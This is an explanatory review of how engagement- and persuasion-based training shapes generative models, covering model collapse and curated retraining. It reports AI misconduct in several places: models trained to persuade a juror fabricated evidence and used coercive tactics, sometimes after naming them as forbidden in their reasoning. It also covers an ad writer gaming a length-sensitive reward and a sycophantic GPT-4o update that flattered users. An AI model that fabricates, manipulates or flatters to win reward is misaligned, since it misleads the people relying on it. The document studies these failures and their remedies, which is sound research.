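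Wei and colleagues instructed the prosecutor to be honest but rewarded it only for what the juror believed. They also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An invented confession could therefore be as persuasive as a real one, and the prosecutor could keep inventing evidence after it had used all the real evidence in a case.

By Bayes' rule, moving such a juror from 10% to 59%, the smaller model's average before training, takes evidence 13 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. Moving the juror from 10% to 96% takes evidence 216 times as likely. Many real cases don't contain evidence that strong, but a prosecutor can always invent it. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten note that was not on the list. It also cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the trial was held no later than 1913.

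The smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror demanded stronger proof but could not check it, so training favoured claims that sounded like strong proof.

Honest persuasion also worked in the 8,800 games that Wei and colleagues analysed. After adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the type of prompt, they found that false information, distortion of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief, but so were logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early). Because the reward did not depend on honesty, the model learned whichever tactics were easiest to find and earned the most reward.

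Training both encouraged fabrication and weakened the models' ability to recognize it. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. Later versions of the models judged more of the same false claims to be true than earlier versions did, and they made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked outside it.

Both models also made substantially more false claims on tasks outside their training, when they had to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice. The larger model's count more than doubled.

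These results show what can happen when training rewards a generator for persuading people who can't check the facts. A feed differs in both respects, since a post can get a click without changing anyone's mind, and nobody assures users that the posts are true. But users rarely have the source in front of them, and they have less reason than the juror to look for it because they don't have to reach a verdict.

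### Which safeguards kept the persuasion

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies and counted how many of 11 misaligned tactics the models used per game. Four of the tactics distort the facts, for example by giving false information, and seven coerce the juror, for example by making threats or impersonating the court.

Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning the models on honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, reduced it by 45% and 16%. But both remedies became less effective once the models trained for belief alone. In some cases, a model correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its speech.

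Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not help much either. They became almost perfect at recognizing invented claims but used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before, because the reward did not favor true claims over false ones.

What worked best was to change the reward as well. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that a judge model found. The most a prosecutor could gain from a stubborn juror was 0.9, so three tactics would wipe out the whole gain. Together with the detailed prompt and the honest speeches, this penalty produced the following changes after 200 steps:

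| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned tactics per game | −72% | −61% |
| Gain in the juror's belief | +31% | +49% |

The models thus became both more honest and more persuasive. But training for belief alone, with the basic prompt, increased the gain in belief by about 76% and 132%, so the safeguards eliminated more than half of the possible improvement. A company whose competitors train without a penalty would have to accept that loss or make it up another way.

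The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because the judge recorded only whether a tactic was present. A prosecutor who had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalizing each false claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not report testing this.

The same model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the misaligned tactics afterwards, so the prosecutors might have learned to fool it. A human check makes this somewhat less likely. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

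### Lively headlines without clickbait

Developers can also apply a penalty while a model writes, without training the model. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, treat clickbait as the excessive use of ordinary journalistic devices. A question or a vivid word can attract readers honestly, but withholding or exaggerating the main fact makes the headline clickbait.

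Their system rewrites a neutral headline one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two small models score each possible continuation, one for engaging devices and the other for clickbait. The system picks the next token using

log p(token) + a · engagement score − b · clickbait score

where p is the language model's own probability and an editor can set a and b. A high a gives a livelier headline, and a high b gives a more restrained one.

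Aperstein and colleagues conclude that optimizing for engagement need not produce clickbait. Their evidence is five example headlines, without reader ratings or click data, which they leave to future work. So they did not test whether the rewritten headlines attract more readers than the originals, or whether the restrained versions attract as many as the clickbait versions. They also did not train a model on audience response, so the study can't show whether the balance between engagement and restraint would survive such training.

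The examples are only partly encouraging. One plain headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty on, the system rewrote it as "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which omits the contract's value and hints at a scandal. The version written without the penalty kept the figure.

The training data may explain this. Both scoring models were trained on clickbait versions of Reuters headlines written by GPT-4o-mini, so the model meant to reward legitimate engagement learned from examples that used engaging devices only in exaggerated form. As a result, the two scores conflict, and increasing the clickbait penalty may also remove a headline's legitimate appeal.

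### How Meta trained an ad writer on clicks

Meta has trained a generator on the responses of real users. Its Text Generation tool takes an ad that a business has written and suggests new versions. The business can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of the text, and Meta's delivery system then favours those that perform best. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a new model for the tool, called AdLlama:

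1. Meta started with Llama 2 Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to imitate rewritten ads by contractors and a larger language model.
2. It collected past ads for which a business had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Within each pair of texts, it marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner.
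3. It trained a reward model to give winners higher scores. The model estimates the probability that text A beats text B as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is a text's score. If A scores one point more than B, its chance of winning is about 73%.
4. It trained the ad writer by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

In the last step, Meta used the usual reinforcement-learning objective, including the KL term, and subtracted a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long, a mild case of a model exploiting its reward. Meta had also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but comparing pairs was better at telling similar texts apart.

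Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the model that only imitated rewritten ads. They created about 640,000 ad versions. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the test shows a gain but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

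Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. This gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, which may account for part of the gain. The test does not separate this effect from the effect of better writing.

Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the new ads were more or less accurate, a question raised by the laboratory experiments. Nor did they report whether people who clicked went on to buy anything or were glad they had clicked. They acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that overpromises could earn more clicks but fewer purchases per click.

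The test also did not measure effects on other advertisers. Suppose ads in both groups would normally get 310 clicks per 10,000 views. If AdLlama's ads took 10 of those clicks from the other group's ads, the groups would get 320 and 300. That is the same 6.7% difference as in the test, with no increase in total clicks. AdLlama did not change the number of views its advertisers received, so they did not gain clicks by taking views from rivals, but users with limited time and money may still click on one ad instead of another. If so, the advantage would shrink once every advertiser had the model, as in the earlier example of two publishers who both switch to bait.

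Two features of the test probably limited any harm. Businesses, which have legal and commercial reasons to avoid false claims about their products, had to approve each text before it ran. AdLlama was also trained only once, using past ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training it on the results of its own ads so that it can discover new formats. That would begin to create a feedback loop, but one company updating its model would still differ from many creators repeatedly adapting to each other, which is easier to study in simulations. Jiang and colleagues also recommend that future work consider the diversity of ads on the platform.

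Meta has since moved further in this direction. On its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said that more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads, and that it had introduced a tool that helps advertisers use performance data to decide what to make next. Advertisers can therefore adapt their ads to audience response without anyone retraining the underlying model.

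### When users' approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI has had to withdraw a model that it tuned partly for users' approval. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them and praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users and also reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

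The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The users who tried it in a small live comparison seemed to like it, so it would have looked like a success if judged only by approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data, so OpenAI could not attribute the result to the ratings alone. A thumbs-up also differs from a click in a feed because it is an explicit judgment of the answer, while a click may reflect only curiosity. But if training on explicit approval can reward flattery, there is little reason to expect training on clicks to be safer.

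OpenAI quickly withdrew the model, even though many users had rated it highly, because the problem was obvious, public and embarrassing. A slight rise in invented numbers across millions of posts by different accounts would be much harder to notice, and no single company would be responsible for it.

### Meta's plan for generated content

Meta now intends to use generators for much more than ads. On the July 2026 call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and from creators whom users don't follow. Meta expects this to make its services more useful and engaging.

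According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the image model was already available in the Meta AI assistant, in effects for Instagram Stories and, in some countries, in WhatsApp chats. Meta planned to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and its advertising tools. Users can pick a ready-made prompt, apply it to their own photo with one tap and share the result. Their friends can then try the same prompt.

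Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which better images earned a higher reward. The image model learned to correct its own drafts because doing so raised the reward. Meta does not explain who or what judged the images, and it does not say in these announcements that it trained the models on engagement. Its published quality results come from comparisons in which people chose the image they preferred, not from clicks or watch time on its apps.

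Zuckerberg did say on the call that AI products in general benefit from a "flywheel", in which a company learns from how people use a product and improves it. But he was answering a question about Meta's AI laboratory and did not mention the image or video models, so his remark does not establish that Meta trains those models on user behaviour.

Engagement could still shape what people make with the models. If Meta's rankers promote the generated images that get the most response, users will see more of those images and may choose the same prompts for their own. The size of this effect depends on how much generated content reaches people's feeds and how closely users imitate it.

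## What happens when models train on model output

Developers train language and image models partly on web data, which now includes text and pictures that earlier models produced. This is the generator's half of the fourth link in the loop. If each model picks up the errors and omissions of the one before, the result could be model collapse. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how serious the danger is, partly because they make different assumptions about what happens to older data and define "collapse" differently.

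### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one sentence in a dataset of a million mentions a certain village, and a model learns every frequency in the dataset exactly. If the model writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37. If none does, a later model trained only on those sentences can't learn about the village.

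The table extends this example under the assumption that each model trains only on the previous model's output and that the dataset stays the same size.

| Mentions in the original data | Chance of loss after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 14% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that a process like this eventually eliminates every outcome but one. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the dataset. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the amount of public text at about a quadrillion tokens and calculated that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. The figures in the table, by contrast, are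 the same for any large dataset. Total collapse is therefore not a practical danger in this model, but things that people have mentioned only once or twice can vanish within a few generations.

Real models also make errors unrelated to sample size. Shumailov and colleagues point to networks that can't represent the data fully and to training procedures that don't find the best fit. These errors can also remove rare cases, or add content that nobody wrote.

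### The Gaussian case

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, shows the loss of variety more exactly because its mean and variance describe it completely. We draw n points from a Gaussian with variance σ² and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those points most probable. We then draw n points from the new Gaussian and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. Points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the difference in average squared distance is σ²/n. So

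expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

The variance shrinks because maximum likelihood underestimates it on average. After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original, so with n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. The curve's centre also moves a little at random with each refit. After 100 generations, its root-mean-square distance from its original position is about 0.8 original standard deviations.

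The 37% average understates how much variance a typical run loses, because a few lucky runs keep most of theirs. The median run keeps only about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by what happens in a single run, since developers can't afford to train many sequences of large models and average the results.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But the median run still loses almost two thirds of its variance over 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because the tails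 disappear, so the theorem describes two separate failures.

### Replacing the old data

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation of every passage and used the continuations to fine-tune the next generation. When they kept none of the original articles, later generations still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, the degradation was minor.

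Later generations produced more passages that were highly probable under the original model, but also some that it would never have produced. In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text on church architecture. By the fifth generation, the text was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

Part of this loss may have come from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, so it tends to drop unusual wording even in a single generation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the models' perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) eventually levelled off in the 2023 version of the study, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

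Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar experiments with image generators in 2023. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes three cases in those experiments: replacing all the real images with generated ones, adding generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and adding new real images each time. In almost all the experiments, the generated images came only from the latest model. For one generator of human faces, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped growing.

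### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that existing text on the internet remains available after a model is trained. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far.

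When model output replaced the earlier training data, error on stories like the originals rose with each generation, and it rose faster when the models favoured probable words more strongly. When model output was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. After eight rounds of replacement, one model wrote of "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant", while a model trained on accumulated data produced a coherent story about a crab. The amount of data only partly explained the difference, since models trained on replacement collections as large as the accumulated ones still got worse, though more slowly.

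GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows only that later models could preserve simple synthetic stories. It doesn't show that they could preserve the full range of human writing. The results for images were less favourable. With accumulation, a face generator's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

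Linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose that each generation adds T data points with d inputs and noise of variance σ², and that the model from the previous generation supplies the new answers. Then

test error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × growth factor

If each model's output replaces the previous training data, every generation adds the same amount of noise, and the squared error grows by a factor of n over n generations. If the output is added to the earlier data, batch i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the dataset grows but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the terms are 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

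| Generations | Replacement | Growing but wholly synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but the synthetic data still doesn't help here. Training only on the original batch would keep the factor at 1, while training on 100 real batches would reduce it to about 0.01.

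### Two meanings of collapse

Both groups cited the face generator whose error doubled and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error as collapse, so the generator met their definition. It did not meet the definition used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only an increase without limit. The regression result also meets only the first definition, because its error ends up 64% higher but has a limit.

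Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some concern error on real data, which may rise slightly, catastrophically or without limit. Others concern changes in the model's output, which may lose variety, blur or drop categories, miss rare cases, or include invented content. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. This is plausible if any increase in error counts as collapse, but misleading if readers take collapse to mean that the model becomes useless.

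*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) draws a more useful distinction between mitigating degradation, which means keeping later models from getting worse without limit, and preventing it, which means making them at least as good as the first. In the regression model, accumulating data is enough to mitigate degradation.

The definition of model collapse that matters most for the information commons is the loss of rare cases, which a low average error can hide. If one passage in a thousand is about an obscure subject and a model's error on those passages doubles, its average error rises by about 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the work on replacement and accumulation had dealt with average error, which left open how accumulation affects rare cases.

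Counting rare items can be misleading too, because a count can miss losses within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on small pictures of clothing and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The researchers had deliberately distorted some of the generated images between rounds, which moved other items into the bag category and typical bags out of its core. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly undistorted data would cause the same loss.

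### A constant supply of fresh data

People still publish new work, so recent studies add fresh human data in every generation. They also assume that the model can't tell the human data apart from synthetic data. Let f be the share of fresh human data in each new batch.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. When the errors in each generation are small, an error from m generations ago contributes to the current model in proportion to

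(1 − f)^(2m)

An error from five generations ago has only 0.1% of its original weight if half of the data is fresh, but 35% if only 10% is fresh. In a test on artificial data, the output stayed stable over 20 generations with 90% fresh data, degraded moderately with 50%, and spread steadily away from the original with 10%.

A constant supply of fresh data does not remove the drift completely. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines a generator that learns perfectly but stops removing noise slightly early, as real ones do to avoid numerical problems. A little noise remains in every image, and the next model learns it as part of the data. The process settles at a mixture of copies of the original data, blurred to different degrees. If a fraction f of the training data is fresh, the average item in this mixture has been through the generator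 1/f times, or ten times when f is 10%.

The process removes more fine detail than coarse structure. Suppose one pass through the generator removes 1% of a coarse feature and 10% of a fine one. With 10% fresh data, the formulas imply that the loss settles at about 9% of the coarse feature and about half of the fine one. Developers can avoid this particular build-up by moving the stopping point ever closer to zero in later generations, although Khelifa and colleagues proved this only for a generator without other errors.

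### How much human data is enough

These image generators learn from fresh data and the latest model's output, while the web also keeps older material. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, returned to the Gaussian case and let everything accumulate, with human and synthetic data mixed and unlabelled. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

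Σ fₜ × (size of batch t ÷ size of the whole pool after adding it) = ∞

Each term is the share of the pool that is newly added human data. Any constant share of fresh data, however small, is enough for the curve to converge. If batches are equal in size, the human share of each batch can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. The curve converges if that share falls as 1/ln t, which is still 11% in round 10,000, but not if it falls as 1/√t, which is 1% by then.

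A pool that fails this test stops getting closer to the truth, but that is much less serious than collapse under replacement. Turgeman and Tirer's bounds imply that if the first batch contains 100 real points, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the original, even if everything added later is synthetic. Under replacement, 37% of the original variance was left after 100 generations.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) showed that when at least half of each batch is human data, the squared error of an estimated average falls roughly as 1/t after t rounds, as it would with purely human data. When the human fraction f is below half, the error falls as 1/t^(2f). With 10% human data, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many when at least half the data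 is human.

For classification, Amin and colleagues found that standard training can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. Wherever that model is wrong, most of the new labels repeat its mistake, so the rule that best fits them repeats it too. Other algorithms can still learn the right rule whatever share of the labels comes from the previous model, but the proof does not account for how much computation they need.

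In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that a wide class of models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof requires standard technical assumptions. Without some of them, some kinds of model can collapse arbitrarily fast even if the original data stays in the training set.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derived a much stricter condition. Their model chooses from a list of possible outputs, and the amount of human data that guarantees stability depends on δ, the probability of the rarest output in human data. If the model learns perfectly and samples without favouring probable outputs, the condition requires more than 2/δ² human items for each synthetic one. If the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000, that means more than two million to one.

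Marchi and colleagues call this a minimum, but their theorem shows only that it is enough. In the case just described, their own equation reduces to

change in the model = μ × (human distribution − model's distribution)

where μ is the ratio of human to synthetic data, and the model converges for any μ above zero. The condition may be closer to what is needed when models favour probable outputs or learn imperfectly, but the theorem does not establish that.

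### Models that learn from one another

A model trained on the web learns from other models' output as well as its own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of human data. A stable source is one that doesn't change, such as human data or a model that nobody retrains.

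According to one theorem, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no direct or indirect access to a stable source such as human writing. For example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even if that model also learns from a stable source. But two models that learn from each other can both avoid collapse if at least one of them also receives human data. This is mildly reassuring because every large web-trained model has some access to human writing, but the theorem concerns behaviour over many rounds and doesn't show that each model's losses are small.

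Models can also become alike without becoming less accurate. Wu and colleagues describe *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) as suggesting that mutual training can improve models' performance while making them behave more similarly. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites an experiment by Hodel and West, who divided a fixed collection of text among several models and found that concentrating it in fewer models sped up collapse. The number of independent models therefore matters to the commons, as well as the quality of each.

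### How closely the assumptions match the web

No single result has all the features of the real web.

| Result | What resembles the web | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues on replacement | Models learn from what earlier models wrote | Developers discard all or most of the older data |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues on accumulation | Old data remains available | Nobody adds new human work |
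| Khelifa and colleagues on image generators | Fresh and synthetic data arrive together, unlabelled | The mix stays constant, and older data drops out |
| Turgeman and Tirer on vanishing human data | Data accumulates unlabelled, and the human share can fall | The data follows a bell curve |
| Amin and colleagues on standard training | Developers can't separate human from synthetic data | Each new batch is the same size, with the same synthetic share |
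| Marchi and colleagues on the human share | Both kinds of data accumulate | The list of possible outputs is fixed, and so is the ratio of human to synthetic data |
| Wu and colleagues on several models | Each model learns from some of the others | Each model trains only on the latest round of data |

Accumulation with some fresh human data is the closest match to the information commons, which makes unlimited deterioration unlikely. But all of these results treat human writing as a fixed target, although its subject matter changes. A model can't learn about a new law or a new disease from old data, so a fall in human contributions could do harm that the formulas leave out. The results also assume that synthetic data is a random sample of model output, whereas people choose what to publish and rankers determine what spreads.

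### What developers do

Developers are selective about their training data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that filtering has improved while training datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The leading laboratories also have copies of the web from before it contained much AI text.

Many developers use synthetic data on purpose. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, much as Meta's ad-writing model learned partly from ads that a larger model had rewritten. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. This is consistent with the theory, because a fixed teacher model is a stable source and errors have little chance to compound in a single round of imitation.

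Verification helps because it brings in information from outside the loop. For example, a developer can run generated code and keep only the code that works. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* lists such checks, along with fresh real data, among the ways to prevent degradation. But checking a claim about local history or a product's reliability takes a person with the right knowledge, so verification protects some parts of the commons better than others.

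Filters have limits too. Turgeman and Tirer note that reliable detection of generated content remains unsolved. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on a filtered version of this data also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, but it shows that filtering out unwanted subjects can leave a model's traits in the data.

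Filtering and verification also make generators less dependent on new human work. In Yao and colleagues' market, that dependence protected human creators. Measures that protect models from collapse may therefore weaken a developer's incentive to keep people contributing.

The experiments described here used small research models, so they can't establish whether web contamination has degraded any deployed model. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have continued to improve dramatically, which is strong evidence against a general breakdown. This improvement doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because more computing power and better methods could outweigh it. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that average performance would not fail catastrophically but that models would lose some rare cases. They could not say how many or how fast.

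To measure such a loss, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with recent AI-written web text and one without it, and compare them on rare subjects. The test material would have to come from people, because a test that contains the same errors as the training data would not reveal them. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic data has already reached benchmark datasets and the work of paid human annotators.

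## What happens when engagement selects the training data

People who choose which AI output to publish and share influence what later models learn. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset of AI images, contains only the enlarged ones. A model trained on it therefore learns users' preferences along with Midjourney's style.

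*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when each new model trains on the outputs people chose from the previous model.

### How small preferences add up

In their model, a generator produces K candidates and a person picks one. Each item x has a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. The chance of picking x from a given set of candidates is

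e^r(x) ÷ (sum of e^r over all K candidates)

The next generator learns to reproduce the picked items exactly, and the process repeats. With very many candidates, the sum is close to K times the average of e^r in the current output. Since x could also appear in any of the K places, the K cancels out:

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r)

Each round multiplies each item's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

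Suppose that 10% of a pool is sensational and the rest is accurate, and that sensational items have a reward 0.2 higher. This preference is mild, since a person choosing between one item of each kind would pick the sensational one 55% of the time. The odds of drawing a sensational item start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, each round. Sensational items make up about 45% of the pool after 10 rounds and about 86% after 20. If people choose between only two candidates at a time, selection is weaker and the shares are 23% and 44%.

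Ferbach and colleagues point out that repeatedly training a model on the outputs people select is equivalent to reinforcement learning. With many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same model as training directly on the reward with a KL penalty weight, β, of 1/t. Twenty rounds therefore match direct training with β = 0.05. A developer who trains on whatever people picked optimizes for their preferences without measuring them.

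### How much fresh material slows the shift

Now suppose that a fraction f of each round's data comes fresh from the original mix, which is 10% sensational. If s is the current sensational share, then

new s = 0.1·f + (1 − f) × s·e^0.2 ÷ (s·e^0.2 + 1 − s)

| Fresh share of each round's data | Where the sensational share settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 12% |

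The steep fall between 10% and 20% occurs because selection outweighs dilution only if f, the fraction of fresh data, is below about 18%. When sensational items are rare, selection multiplies their share by 1.22 in each round and dilution multiplies it by 1 − f. With 10% fresh data, sensational items would reach about 45% of the pool even if they made up only one in a thousand of the original items. A stronger preference raises the threshold. With a reward gap of 1, it takes 63% fresh data to keep a rare kind of item rare.

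Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected synthetic items make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates each item is selected from. Midjourney generates four candidates, so its threshold is a quarter. The pools in the table settle with far more synthetic data than that, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

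Fresh material limits the rise in sensational content only if it is independent of the selection. Human creators also adapt to what the ranker promotes, so their new work may be more sensational than the original mix. If 30% of the fresh material were sensational instead of 10%, the pool with 20% fresh data would settle at 50% sensational rather than 26%.

### What happens to variety

Selection raises the average of e^r by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the average stops rising only when everything the model produces has the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this variance falls to zero and that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward part of its original output. Very different items would all survive if they tied for the highest reward, but exact ties in engagement are unlikely, so a few formats or subjects could crowd out the rest.

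Ferbach and colleagues tested this on small pictures from ten categories. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When they favoured pictures that a classifier recognized as airplanes, the model was producing almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds. The preference was extreme, since a picture classified with certainty as an airplane was almost 150 times as likely to be selected as one classified with certainty as something else.

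In a second test, which is more relevant to engagement, the researchers favoured pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the category. The categories still became uneven, because some were easier for the classifier to recognize. A ranker that isn't designed to favour any subject could likewise drive out subjects that get fewer clicks. When two thirds of the training data was real, the categories stayed roughly equal, although the average reward still rose.

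*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows that variety can survive retraining on selected output if the selectors have different preferences, but declines quickly if one objective dominates. To extend the earlier example, suppose that one group prefers sensational items by 0.2 and another prefers accurate items by 0.2. If each group makes half of the selections, the pool settles at half sensational and half accurate. If either group makes more than about 55% of them, its favourite kind eventually takes over. Stronger preferences make coexistence easier. With a gap of 2, both kinds survive unless one group makes more than 88% of the selections. A training set that draws on what many separate audiences like should therefore keep more variety than one made from the most popular posts overall.

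Selection can also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this with the same kind of small pictures. It found that adding real data moved the model's output back towards the mix in the real data, but a limited amount was not enough to offset malicious selection. This matters when engagement selects the data because likes and views are easier to fake than a considered judgment.

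### Training language models on popular posts

The mathematics above concerns which items a model produces, but training on popular material might also affect abilities unrelated to the material's subject. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using posts from X. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so most were probably written by people, and the experiment is about selection rather than synthetic data.

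From a collection of a million posts, Xing and colleagues made two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each:

- The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total.
- The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement at all.

Four existing models received further training on one set or the other, with three passes through the data. Each model then received the same brief training in following instructions. One test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions, and the models were prompted to think step by step before answering. The other, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines information in a long text.

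| Model | Science: original | Science: control | Science: junk | Long text: original | Long text: control | Long text: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
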